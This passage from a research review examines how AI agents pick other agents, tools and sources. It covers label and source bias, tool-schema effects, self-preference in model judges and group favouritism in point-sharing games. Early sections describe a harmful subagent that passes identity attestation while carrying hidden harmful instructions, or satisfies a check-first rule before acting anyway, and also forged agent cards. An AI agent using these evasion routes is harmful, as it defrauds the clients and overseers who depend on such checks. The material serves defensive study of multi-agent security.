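| Check before action | 17.3 (6) | 17.7 (2) | 21.6 (6) |
| Attest identity | 24.1 (4) | 16.9 (1) | 23.4 (6) |

Mao and colleagues report that hiding identity was the most consistently helpful remedy, improving results in 20 of 24 comparisons. It reduced failures to recognise a risk by 6 to 9 points in every harness. But final harm increased slightly in two of the three harnesses, and no remedy reduced it in all three. The published scores have no margins of error, so the small changes may be noise.

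Hiding identity is also the cleanest test of labels in TrustFork, because it does not change the pool or the order of the list. This assumes that it ran on the same tasks as the default. One of the eight measures scores how far the orchestrator gave out authority that the evidence did not support. Hiding identity lowered this score only slightly, from 4.7 to 4.6 in OpenCode, 5.2 to 4.8 in OpenClaw and 4.5 to 4.4 in Pi. Labels therefore do not seem to have caused this orchestrator to misplace much authority on average, though true labels may have helped in some tasks and false ones hurt in others. Hiding identity also changed which labels the judge saw, which could have affected the judge's scores.

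Checking before action did fairly well in OpenCode and Pi but made six of the eight measures worse in OpenClaw, where few safer responses reached the orchestrator. It also more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds. The rule's obvious weakness is that the subagent making a change can also do the required check, so a harmful subagent could read a file to satisfy the rule and then proceed.

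Attestation increased final harm in all three harnesses, although the increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points. Attestation proves which model a subagent runs on, but not what instructions it was given. In TrustFork, the harmful subagent can be a genuine copy of a respected model with a harmful goal in its private instructions. Such a subagent passes attestation, and the orchestrator may then trust it more. Mao and colleagues give this explanation, which is plausible, but they did not measure the orchestrator's confidence. In Pi, attestation improved six of the other measures.

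The signature on an agent card has the same limitation, and unsigned cards are easy to imitate. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find a genuine card among ten forged look-alikes. The models failed about 82% of the time on average, compared with about 90% for a random pick. Some forgeries differed from the original only in a version number, so the models had little information to tell them apart.

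Deceptive wording is easier to detect than a near-perfect copy. *We Have All the Cards* used language models to screen cards before a client contacts the agent. The best model caught 97.0% of the manipulations that the researchers inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of synthetic attacks, the detection rate ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models, so protection depends heavily on which model does the screening.

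## Do agents choose services and tools by source or by merit?

The best evidence on how AI agents choose between competing offers concerns websites and software tools, not agents for hire. But a shopping agent comparing two shops faces much the same problem as the company that needs a payment agent. Each sees a short text, usually written by the seller, next to a name it may recognise. The experiments measure how much the name affects the choice when the offers are about equally good.

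### Equal items from different websites

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, the model wrote a query, ran a live web search and got up to ten results, each with a title, snippet and web address. It could select every result worth showing the user but could not open the pages. They counted a result's web domain, such as walmart.com, as its source.

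To compare results that fit the request equally well, the researchers had a separate model check each result against every requirement, such as "machine washable" or "under $50", with the source hidden. The model's judgments agreed with human annotators' about as well as the annotators' agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results in the same list that came from different websites but met exactly the same requirements.

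To cancel out the effect of position, they showed a list of ten results ten times, moving every item along by one place each time so that it appeared once in every position. They could then compare an agent's decisions about two matched items when each was in the same position, for all ten positions. They used a statistical model for paired comparisons to score each source. The score estimates how much more often the agent selects that source's items than those of an average source.

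For the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs had scores significantly different from zero. The median score was +15 percentage points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. Models from different developers mostly agreed. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and avoided by another, GPT-5.4-nano. The models could agree because they were trained on similar text or because the websites really do differ.

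The researchers also paired items where one met exactly one more requirement than the other, and looked at cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent picked the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). When the sources were swapped, it picked the worse item 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time.

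These numbers probably overstate how often the agents made a mistake. In shopping, the common sources that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A video about a rug may meet every requirement on the judge's list, but a user who wants to buy the rug may still be better off with a shop. Song and colleagues also classified the sources using the same runs, so an item that was attractive for some other reason could raise its source's score and then win these comparisons too.

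### Hiding and swapping the source

The researchers next tested whether agents respond to the source itself. They showed 11 of the models the same lists without web addresses and with source names in the text replaced by "the website", then restored the addresses and names. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

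The typical scores for common sources were about three times as large as these changes. Much of the original preference therefore probably came from the items, although the two averages cover different sets of sources. Removing a name may also fail to hide the source. One masked eBay listing still gave the item's condition, the quantity available and a 12-digit item number, so a model could easily tell that it came from eBay.

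To avoid this problem, the researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source, and removed the source names from the text. The model had to choose one item from each pair, both with the original web addresses and with the addresses swapped. Each version was shown with the items in both orders.

In all 36 combinations of model and domain, the model chose items more often under the preferred address than under the avoided one. For products, the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose an item 82% of the time under a preferred address and 18% under an avoided one. The differences were smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (3 to 24 points), and three of the hotel results were not statistically significant.

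The swap shows that the displayed source affects the choice, but the effect isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent can use an address to predict what kind of page it will find, so it may reasonably take a product description under youtube.com for a video. The forced choice could also make the effect look larger than it is in an ordinary search, where an agent can select both items.

### How training can create a shortcut

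Song and colleagues also tested how a model might come to favour a source. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two responses more likely, to train three small models to choose between two products. One product always met exactly one more requirement than the other, and the training always rewarded choosing that product. The products carried invented source names, such as Kelto and Varnis, so the models could have no prior associations with them.

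The researchers varied how often one of the two names appeared on the better product. They then tested the models on new pairs that met the same requirements, showing each product under both names and in both positions.

| Training pairs in which the name was on the better product | Choices of that name between equal products |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |

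This is close to a laboratory version of statistical discrimination. In the 80% condition, the name predicted the better product during training, and the models kept using it when the products were equal, even though the product text had always contained the evidence that determined which was better.

Using the name can be sound if a model often misreads the text. Suppose its reading of the two descriptions identifies the better product with probability r. If the text favours Varnis but Kelto is usually better, the odds that the Varnis product is better are

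r / (1 − r) × 0.2 / 0.8.

The model should follow the text if r is above 0.8 and the name if r is below 0.8. Similarly, the agents that passed over an item meeting one more requirement were justified only if the source was a better guide to the user's needs than the snippet. That is plausible when the alternative is a YouTube video, but harder to defend when the choice is between two hotel booking sites.

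Existing models' preferences among sources also resemble beliefs about each source's average quality. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, those whose items met more requirements on average also had higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The models may have learned this pattern in training, but a correlation can't show that. Sites whose items meet more requirements may also write better listings in ways that the judge did not measure.

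Balanced training data can weaken the habit of choosing by source. Before the extra training, the three small models chose Amazon 54% to 63% of the time over an equally good product from eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. After training in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. This training also removes any accurate information about quality that the models could get from the seller's name, which is a loss if the product descriptions are poor.

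### Guessing a missing price

A source can also stand in for a single missing fact. In one example, a user wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither the eBay listing nor the Walmart listing gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's because of "typical Walmart pricing". To test how much such guesses matter, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of products from a preferred and an avoided source that met the same requirements. They then made one of three changes:

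- **Supplied price:** they added the same acceptable price to both products.
- **General instruction:** they told the model that the web address had no relation to the product's price.
- **Counter-belief:** they told the model that the avoided retailer usually sells cheap products.

The table shows how often each model chose the item from the preferred source.

| Model | No change | Supplied price | General instruction | Counter-belief |
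|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped because the models no longer had to infer it. The general instruction told them not to infer the price from the source, but they had no other way to estimate it. Following the instruction should have worked about as well as supplying the price. For Tulu, however, supplying the price lowered the share by 28.3 points, while the instruction lowered it by only 0.1, so the model seems to have kept inferring the price from the source.

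The counter-belief gave the models a new reason to choose the other product, so it could work even where the original preference had nothing to do with price, as the result for Qwen3.5-27B suggests. Song and colleagues point out that it offsets the preference without removing its cause, and that the operator must already know which source the model avoids. The counter-belief may also be false, in which case the operator has replaced one wrong belief with another.

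Supplying the price removed between 6% (Qwen3.5-27B) and 75% (Tulu) of the preference above an even split. Other guesses, such as those about returns, delivery or whether the item is genuine, may explain some of the rest. Differences between the listings probably explain another part, because this test seems to have shown each listing only under its own source, whereas the swap test showed it under both. In the swap test, the same five models chose the product with the preferred address 60% to 82% of the time, compared with 69% to 96% here. Any remaining preference could be taste, but none of these tests isolates it. To do that, an auditor would need to supply every fact that matters to the user and then swap the names.

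### Does the source suit the task?

A preference for a source is easier to defend if it changes with the task. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested this with 12 mostly small models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model saw two versions of the same news story, research paper or product under different source names and was asked which was better. The content was equivalent, so any consistent preference had to come from the name.

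The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. These models' choices evidently depended on more than how famous a name was. A journal's subject does help indicate which papers belong there. But there were exceptions, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry*, which ranked above a specialist translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics.

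Khan and colleagues also found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly. Smaller models had weaker preferences and agreed less. Training on shared web text may explain the agreement, but later training also affects preferences. A DeepSeek model and Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B started from the same base but had markedly different preferences.

Models mostly treated a source's name, web address and social media handle alike if they looked similar. A source could lose its advantage when they looked different. For example, GPT-4.1-nano preferred "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit models' preference for a trusted source by choosing a handle that resembles its name. They did not test fake handles, so the size of that risk is unclear.

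The researchers also replaced names with credentials to see whether models preferred the stronger ones. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which measures how often a journal's recent articles are cited. They were less consistent about news sources, with some preferring outlets with more followers and others preferring fewer. Rankings also changed depending on whether a source's age was written as "established in" a given year or as the equivalent number of "years old". A credential therefore seems more useful to a model if it has a clear connection to the quality in question, as citations do for research.

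A model's stated views were a poor guide to its choices, as Buyl and colleagues had found with trust questionnaires. The match between its stated ranking and the one implied by its choices varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more when it chose between articles. Stated preferences were also generally stronger than those implied by choices.

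In a test with real news about 3,855 events, the models chose between articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Lei and colleagues had more success telling agents to judge a peer's answer on its merits.

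Telling models what to look for worked better. Khan and colleagues had models choose between Amazon sellers whose names they were unlikely to know. The offers included information such as price, delivery time and customer ratings. When the prompt told GPT-4.1-nano to focus on cost, the model chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When the prompt emphasised speed, the model chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

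### What a tool's interface reveals

A tool's description partly advertises it, but its parameter schema also shows what inputs the tool can accept. Li and colleagues, who counted 169 MCP tool entries called send_email, also tested which parts of an entry affect a model's choice. They gave five models requests for five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. In most tests, the candidate tools differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the schema. They balanced the order of the tools and adjusted for any remaining effect of position.

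The schema had the largest and most consistent effect. Models favoured tools with separate fields, such as an order's customer, item and quantity, over tools that grouped the same fields into one object. When three tools for creating a software issue differed only in this way, the models chose one with separate fields in at least 93% of trials. Models also tended to favour tools whose descriptions explained the fields, but tool names rarely mattered. When three such tools differed only in their own names, four of the five models chose the first in the list 79% to 96% of the time.

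None of the five pairs of server names contrasted a well-known provider with an unknown one, so the result doesn't show that a famous provider's name would have little effect. Three pairs were generic, such as "email-server" and "message-server", and in the other two both names mentioned GitHub.

Some schema effects reflect a reasonable guess about whether a tool fits the task. Renaming an email tool's field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices from about half to between 1% and 10%, probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal account number and the user had supplied an email address. Renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. The drop largely disappeared when both tools described the field in the same words. As with the missing price, the models relied less on guessing once the prompt included the missing information.

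The most informative cue was a field that the request required. When the user wanted to copy a second person into the email and only one tool had a "cc" field, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Without such a request, they chose it about half the time. But when the tool with the "cc" field also had a field named "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose a tool that could not copy anyone in. A misleading field name could therefore outweigh a capability the user had explicitly asked for.

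The same schema can suit one request and not another. When a request gave a software repository's owner and name separately, all five models favoured a tool with two fields. When the request combined them in one path, this preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with a single field. Li and colleagues conclude that models use the schema to judge whether a tool fits the request. That seems right for these cases, but the grouped fields could hold the same order details as the separate ones, so some of the preference may just be for a simpler form.

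### Familiar tools and even shares

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how seven models chose between real tools that could do the same job. It used ten groups of five tools, including groups for weather forecasts and language detection, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the order in which the tools were listed. To give all five tools in an average group an equal share, 25% to 37% of the choices would have had to go to other tools, depending on the model. Most of the newer models also tended to favour the same tools.

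The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but a formula combining this match with six other features, such as the tool's age and number of parameters, explained less than 40% of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity in one group but changed it very little in another.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling the parameters' descriptions had less effect than scrambling the tool's description. They scrambled only the text that explained each parameter, whereas Li and colleagues changed the names and structure of the fields in their MCP study. Both results can be true if models read a field's explanation mostly when its name is unclear.

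Exposure during training can also make a model choose a tool more often. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, including blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting lists. The tool's share within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with almost all of the increase in the first third of the training. This was still below the 20% that each tool in the group would have had if the shares were equal.

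Song and colleagues had taught their models to associate a name with better products, but this text mainly made a tool more familiar. The model may have concluded that a tool with so much written about it must be good, or it may have learned what the tool does. The number of mentions can't explain every preference, though. Khan and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for news sources that appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many more of these documents than CNN or the BBC, but it ranked low and they ranked high.

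To spread the choices more evenly, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request and then picked one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. With random picking, 11% of GPT-4.1 mini's choices would have to move to make the spread even, down from 34%. Picking at random makes sense if the tools are interchangeable, but the researchers grouped them by function, not by measured accuracy or reliability, so a preference for one of them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

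### From shops and tools to agents

Missing information is probably an even bigger problem when agents choose other agents. Agent cards don't list failure rates, so a client may guess them from the provider's name, as the shopping agents did with prices. The company could test the candidates and put their success rates in the prompt. It could also have the client ask every candidate for the same missing facts before it sees their names, although a dishonest provider can lie. Telling the client to ignore the names would probably help less.

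The company should also state its requirements explicitly, for example by requesting "a transfer in Norwegian kroner to a business account". The client can then compare the request with the skills on each card, much as the request for a copy could be compared with the email tools. But a skill on a card is only a claim, whereas a tool's schema at least determines which fields a call may contain. An agent that accepts ordinary text can agree to almost any request.

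A familiar name may be a less reliable guide to an agent than to a shop. People have written about Amazon and Walmart for decades, but many agents are new, and a bank's reputation may reveal little about the payment agent it launched last month. A client that learned to rely on web domains, which are hard to forge, could also trust easily copied labels, such as model names, too much.

The consequences of a wrong choice also differ. Most of the search agents' mistakes would leave a user with a worse list of products, and the tool experiments recorded only which tool the model called, whereas a payment agent can lose the company's money. Picking at random from all the agents that claim to make foreign transfers would treat their providers equally, but if a thief ran one of the three candidates, the company would hire the thief one time in three.

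## Do agents recognise and favour writing that resembles their own?

Even if a system hides every agent's name and model, each message still has a style. The company's agent might prefer one of three unlabelled replies because of how it reads. It can use style as a clue to which model wrote a reply only if the text carries marks of that model and the agent can detect them. But it can favour a style without recognising the model behind it.

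### Marks of the author

Language models can often be identified from their writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on most of them. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining replies, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words within each reply barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the evidence is in each model's choice of words. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, and a classifier picked the right one of four sizes of Qwen2.5 only 59.8% of the time.

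The effect of rewriting depends on the classifier's training. Sun and colleagues got over 90% accuracy on replies that another model had rephrased or translated, but they trained their classifiers on rewritten text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested a detector trained only on originals, using passages about financial risk from seven models. Its accuracy was 98.7% on originals and 96.7% after translation into another language and back, but it fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a model rewrote the passages in the style of company filings. A similar detector also trained on rewritten examples reached at least 99.3%. The marks therefore survive a rewrite, but a reader unfamiliar with that kind of rewrite will miss many of them.

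It may be easier to tell that a model wrote a text than to tell which model wrote it. Armstrong's detector separated model-written from human-written passages almost perfectly after every rewrite, but it may have been helped by the fact that the model-written passages were summaries and the human ones were extracts. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), a classifier identified 95% of AI-written English texts before a commercial paraphrasing tool reworked them, but only 34% afterwards.

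### Can a model read the marks?

These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a client may see one short message. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a text and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right about 10–11% of the time, no better than guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with these families. An unfamiliar agent that writes well might therefore be mistaken for a famous model.

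The same models did badly when Bai and colleagues asked them only whether they had written a text themselves. Their average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

Other researchers had reported that models do recognise their own writing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models in several formats and found that the format explains much of the disagreement. Models did better when they compared two texts side by side than when they judged one alone. They also tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own, so they scored well when the other text came from a weaker model and worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. But quality did not explain all of their success in the side-by-side format, where St. Amand and colleagues estimated that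 21 of 23 model configurations would beat chance against an equally capable writer, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin.

### Model-written against human-written descriptions

A model that can't name a text's author may still respond to that author's style. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a description of every item. Each model then saw a human description next to a model's description of the same item and had to recommend one. The researchers showed every pair in both orders.

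For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list and the title. For papers, they wrote an abstract from the full text. For films, they had only the title and year, so they relied on memory. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, were given the same choices for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing which texts were model-written. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written text.

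| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues define bias as how much more models favour model-written text than people do. By that measure, the bias was large for products, moderate for papers and absent for film summaries written by GPT-3.5. The product result is the most convincing, because the two summaries of a film could mention different parts of the plot. The researchers acknowledge that their human baseline was small, with six judges for each kind of item.

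In *Reply to Yu et al.* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues describe the result as a possible "halo effect", in which models treat a characteristic AI style as evidence that the product itself is better. That would be an error, since both texts described the same product. The choice may also have been little more than a tie-break, because in an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), the prompt required a decision even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse a product the models would have accepted because of its description.

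The results also don't show that each model favours its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data, adjusting for how much all five models liked each writer's text and how much each model liked model-written text in general. After these adjustments, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, so they seem to share a taste. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

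### Recognition or familiarity?

In experiments, models that grade answers often show self-preference, rating their own output more highly than other judges would or than its quality warrants. According to *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own text more often than chance, and suggested that stronger self-recognition goes with stronger self-preference.

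Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on perplexity. This is a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. If the text has N tokens and the model gives token i a probability p(i) after reading everything before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(i)).

Self-preference may be one case of a general preference for familiar text, which wouldn't require a judge to recognise its own writing. In Żatuchin's summary, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever had written it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability.

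St. Amand and colleagues tested the link between self-recognition and self-preference by changing which text a model recognised as its own. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, then had it rank answers from many models. It moved that Qwen model's answers up by 1.14 places on average. A Qwen model trained to identify another GPT-OSS model's text as its own moved that text up by 0.33 places. These results support Panickssery's account, although the training may have taught the models to pick a certain style whatever the question. The experiment also can't show where an ordinary model's self-preference comes from.

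The most recent large test suggests that a judge doesn't need to see a name. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight unlabelled answers to every question. Their main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own author.

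Every model favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 2.94 places and Qwen 3.8 27B by 0.32. On 200 of the questions, naming each answer's author reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Simple win rates would have been a misleading measure of this bias. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, and its bias was only about one place.

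Keeping the answer fixed controls for differences in quality but not opinion. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it and then give higher ratings to answers that recommend it, whatever their style. Żatuchin raises this problem about an experiment in which models read passages they had generated themselves. The same problem may also explain why self-preference was clear for medical answers but not for product descriptions, which the models wrote from a common list of facts. Another possible explanation is that the medical study used much newer models.

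Studies with stricter controls tend to find less self-preference. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer only because it fails to detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares such votes with the judge's votes for wrong answers from a similar model. According to Żatuchin, only about half of the previously reported cases remained after this comparison. Żatuchin also cites a study of 20 judges and pairs of equally good answers, in which eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

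In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found that raw scores ranged from 1.09 points in favour of a judge's own work (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points against it (a Qwen model). Most of the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls, but Żatuchin notes that labelling a text as the judge's own still shifted its scores. Labels also affected votes more than style did in the voting games run by Del Giudice and colleagues.

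AI judges may also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, never let a judge score its own output, but according to Żatuchin they still found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for models from the judge's family. In hiring, research by Jiannan Xu, described in TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, suggests that screening models favour résumés written by the same model over those written by people or other models.

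### Style as a proxy and style as quality

Whether a preference for style is a mistake depends on the job. A well-written first message is a sample of the work if the company wants an agent to write to its customers. It is little evidence of how well an agent will send money, unless its style identifies the underlying model and the model predicts success. Length is similarly ambiguous. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, which could reflect useful detail or just an appearance of thoroughness.

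To isolate the effect of style, the company could list the facts of two offers, such as the fee, the delivery time and the checks on account numbers. Several models and a person would each turn both lists into messages of about the same length. A checker who doesn't know who wrote each message would compare it with its list, because a rewrite that drops a fee changes the offer. The client would then choose between the two offers repeatedly, with each offer shown in every style and position. If it picks the same offer more often in one style than in another, the difference is the effect of style.

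The company could then raise the fee on the offer in the preferred style until the client picks it only half the time. If that takes an increase of 2 euros, the style is worth 2 euros to the client. To test whether familiarity explains the preference, the company could compare messages by different authors that have the same perplexity for the client's model. If the client still prefers its own model's messages, familiarity as measured by perplexity does not fully explain the preference. As in an audit of labels, test transfers would help distinguish an accurate belief about the style from a mistaken belief or a taste.

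A related experiment, which Żatuchin attributes to Chen and colleagues, put both answers a judge was comparing into the same style. This cut self-preference by a third to a half. Some of the remaining self-preference may come from content, and some from marks the rewriting left behind.

### The cost of copying a style

Disguising a style takes little effort. Armstrong's rewriting model made one attempt per passage, without access to the detector. After it rewrote passages in the style of company filings, a detector named a single wrong source for 41% of them, even though it could have abstained. Armstrong did not test whether a model can pass for one particular rival, which may be harder.

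Instead of imitating a well-known model's writing, a dishonest provider could pay for that model to write its agent card and first message, then run a cheaper model to make the transfers. Even a client that identified the author perfectly would learn only which model wrote the message, not which one makes the transfers.

A polished style becomes less informative as providers of weaker agents start to buy it, just as a label does when it is forged. A client that still trusts the style without checking can lose money.

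If a client favours polished text, providers will have to keep paying to produce it. People who write their own offers may likewise have to pay for a model's help to get equal consideration, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

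## Does an individual track record displace the group label?

As an agent's track record grows, a client should rely less on the agent's group and more on the record. How quickly this should happen depends on how sure the client was about the group at the start.

Before an agent has done any work, the client can describe its belief about the agent's success rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution's two parameters, a and b, work like successes and failures that the client has already seen. After s real successes and f real failures, the expected success rate is

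(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

Suppose the client starts with Beta(19,1) for an agent from the known provider and Beta(4,1) for one from the unknown provider. The expected rates are then 0.95 and 0.80, as in the earlier examples. The client is also more certain of the first estimate, which has the weight of 20 past jobs, while the second has the weight of five.

| Clean jobs so far | Known provider's agent | Unknown provider's agent | Gap (points) |
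|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 83.3% | 11.9 |
| 5 | 96.0% | 90.0% | 6.0 |
| 15 | 97.1% | 95.0% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 0.1 |

With 10 euros to gain and 90 to lose, the threshold for delegating is a 90% chance of success. The unknown provider's agent reaches that threshold after five clean jobs, and needs 15 to get to where the known provider's agent started. If nobody hires it, its estimated chance of success stays at 80%.

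After a single failure, the unknown agent needs 14 successes instead of five to reach the threshold. The known provider's agent can fail its first job and still have an expected success rate of 0.905. The same record can therefore lead to different decisions. If both agents succeed in 18 of 20 jobs, the estimate is 0.925 for the known provider's agent and 0.88 for the unknown agent, so the client should hire only the former.

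Building a track record also costs money. A client that hires an unknown agent for up to five jobs, stopping at the first failure, loses about 20 euros on average and has a 44% chance of seeing all five succeed. The loss can be worthwhile only if the client has much more work to assign later.

### Labels and history in a points game

The most detailed evidence on how agents combine labels with past conduct comes from a point-sharing game. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of agents with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of each group, and a log records who gave what to whom. Each agent then makes several separate decisions about an insider (a member of its own group)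 and an outsider. Favouritism is the points it gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider.

The agent has to give away all ten points in the costless version of the decision, but can keep as many as it likes in the costly version. The label effect is the favouritism that visible labels add when the agent has no log. The history effect is the favouritism that the log adds when the labels are visible.

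| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
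| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

In the costless version, the label effect was above 3 points for twelve of the OpenAI models. It fell by about 2 to 7 points for all twelve when giving had a cost, and their median fell from more than 6 points to about 2. The history effect was small in the costless version, where the models already gave insiders most of the points based on the label alone. In the costly version, it reached about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Peers' labels also had large effects in the quiz experiments by Soffer and colleagues, where the model lost nothing by answering wrongly, so those effects might also shrink when something is at stake.

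The label effect fell partly because agents that keep points have fewer to hand out. When Chen changed one prompt to let agents keep points, they kept about four of the ten, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If the agents showed no favouritism without labels, they gave the insider about 4.3 points and the outsider 1.7, so the insider still got over 70% of what they gave away. Agents with a log kept far fewer points for themselves, which inflated the history effect by leaving more to divide unequally.

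The history effect also extended to strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers, one with each label, who had not yet interacted with anyone. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents with a log favoured the newcomer with their own group's label more than agents without a log did. For GPT-4.1 mini, the log increased favouritism between strangers by 3.49 points, almost as much as the 3.77 between familiar agents. An arbitrary label can therefore gain influence within a few rounds because of how the agents who carry it have behaved.

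### When a member's record contradicts its group

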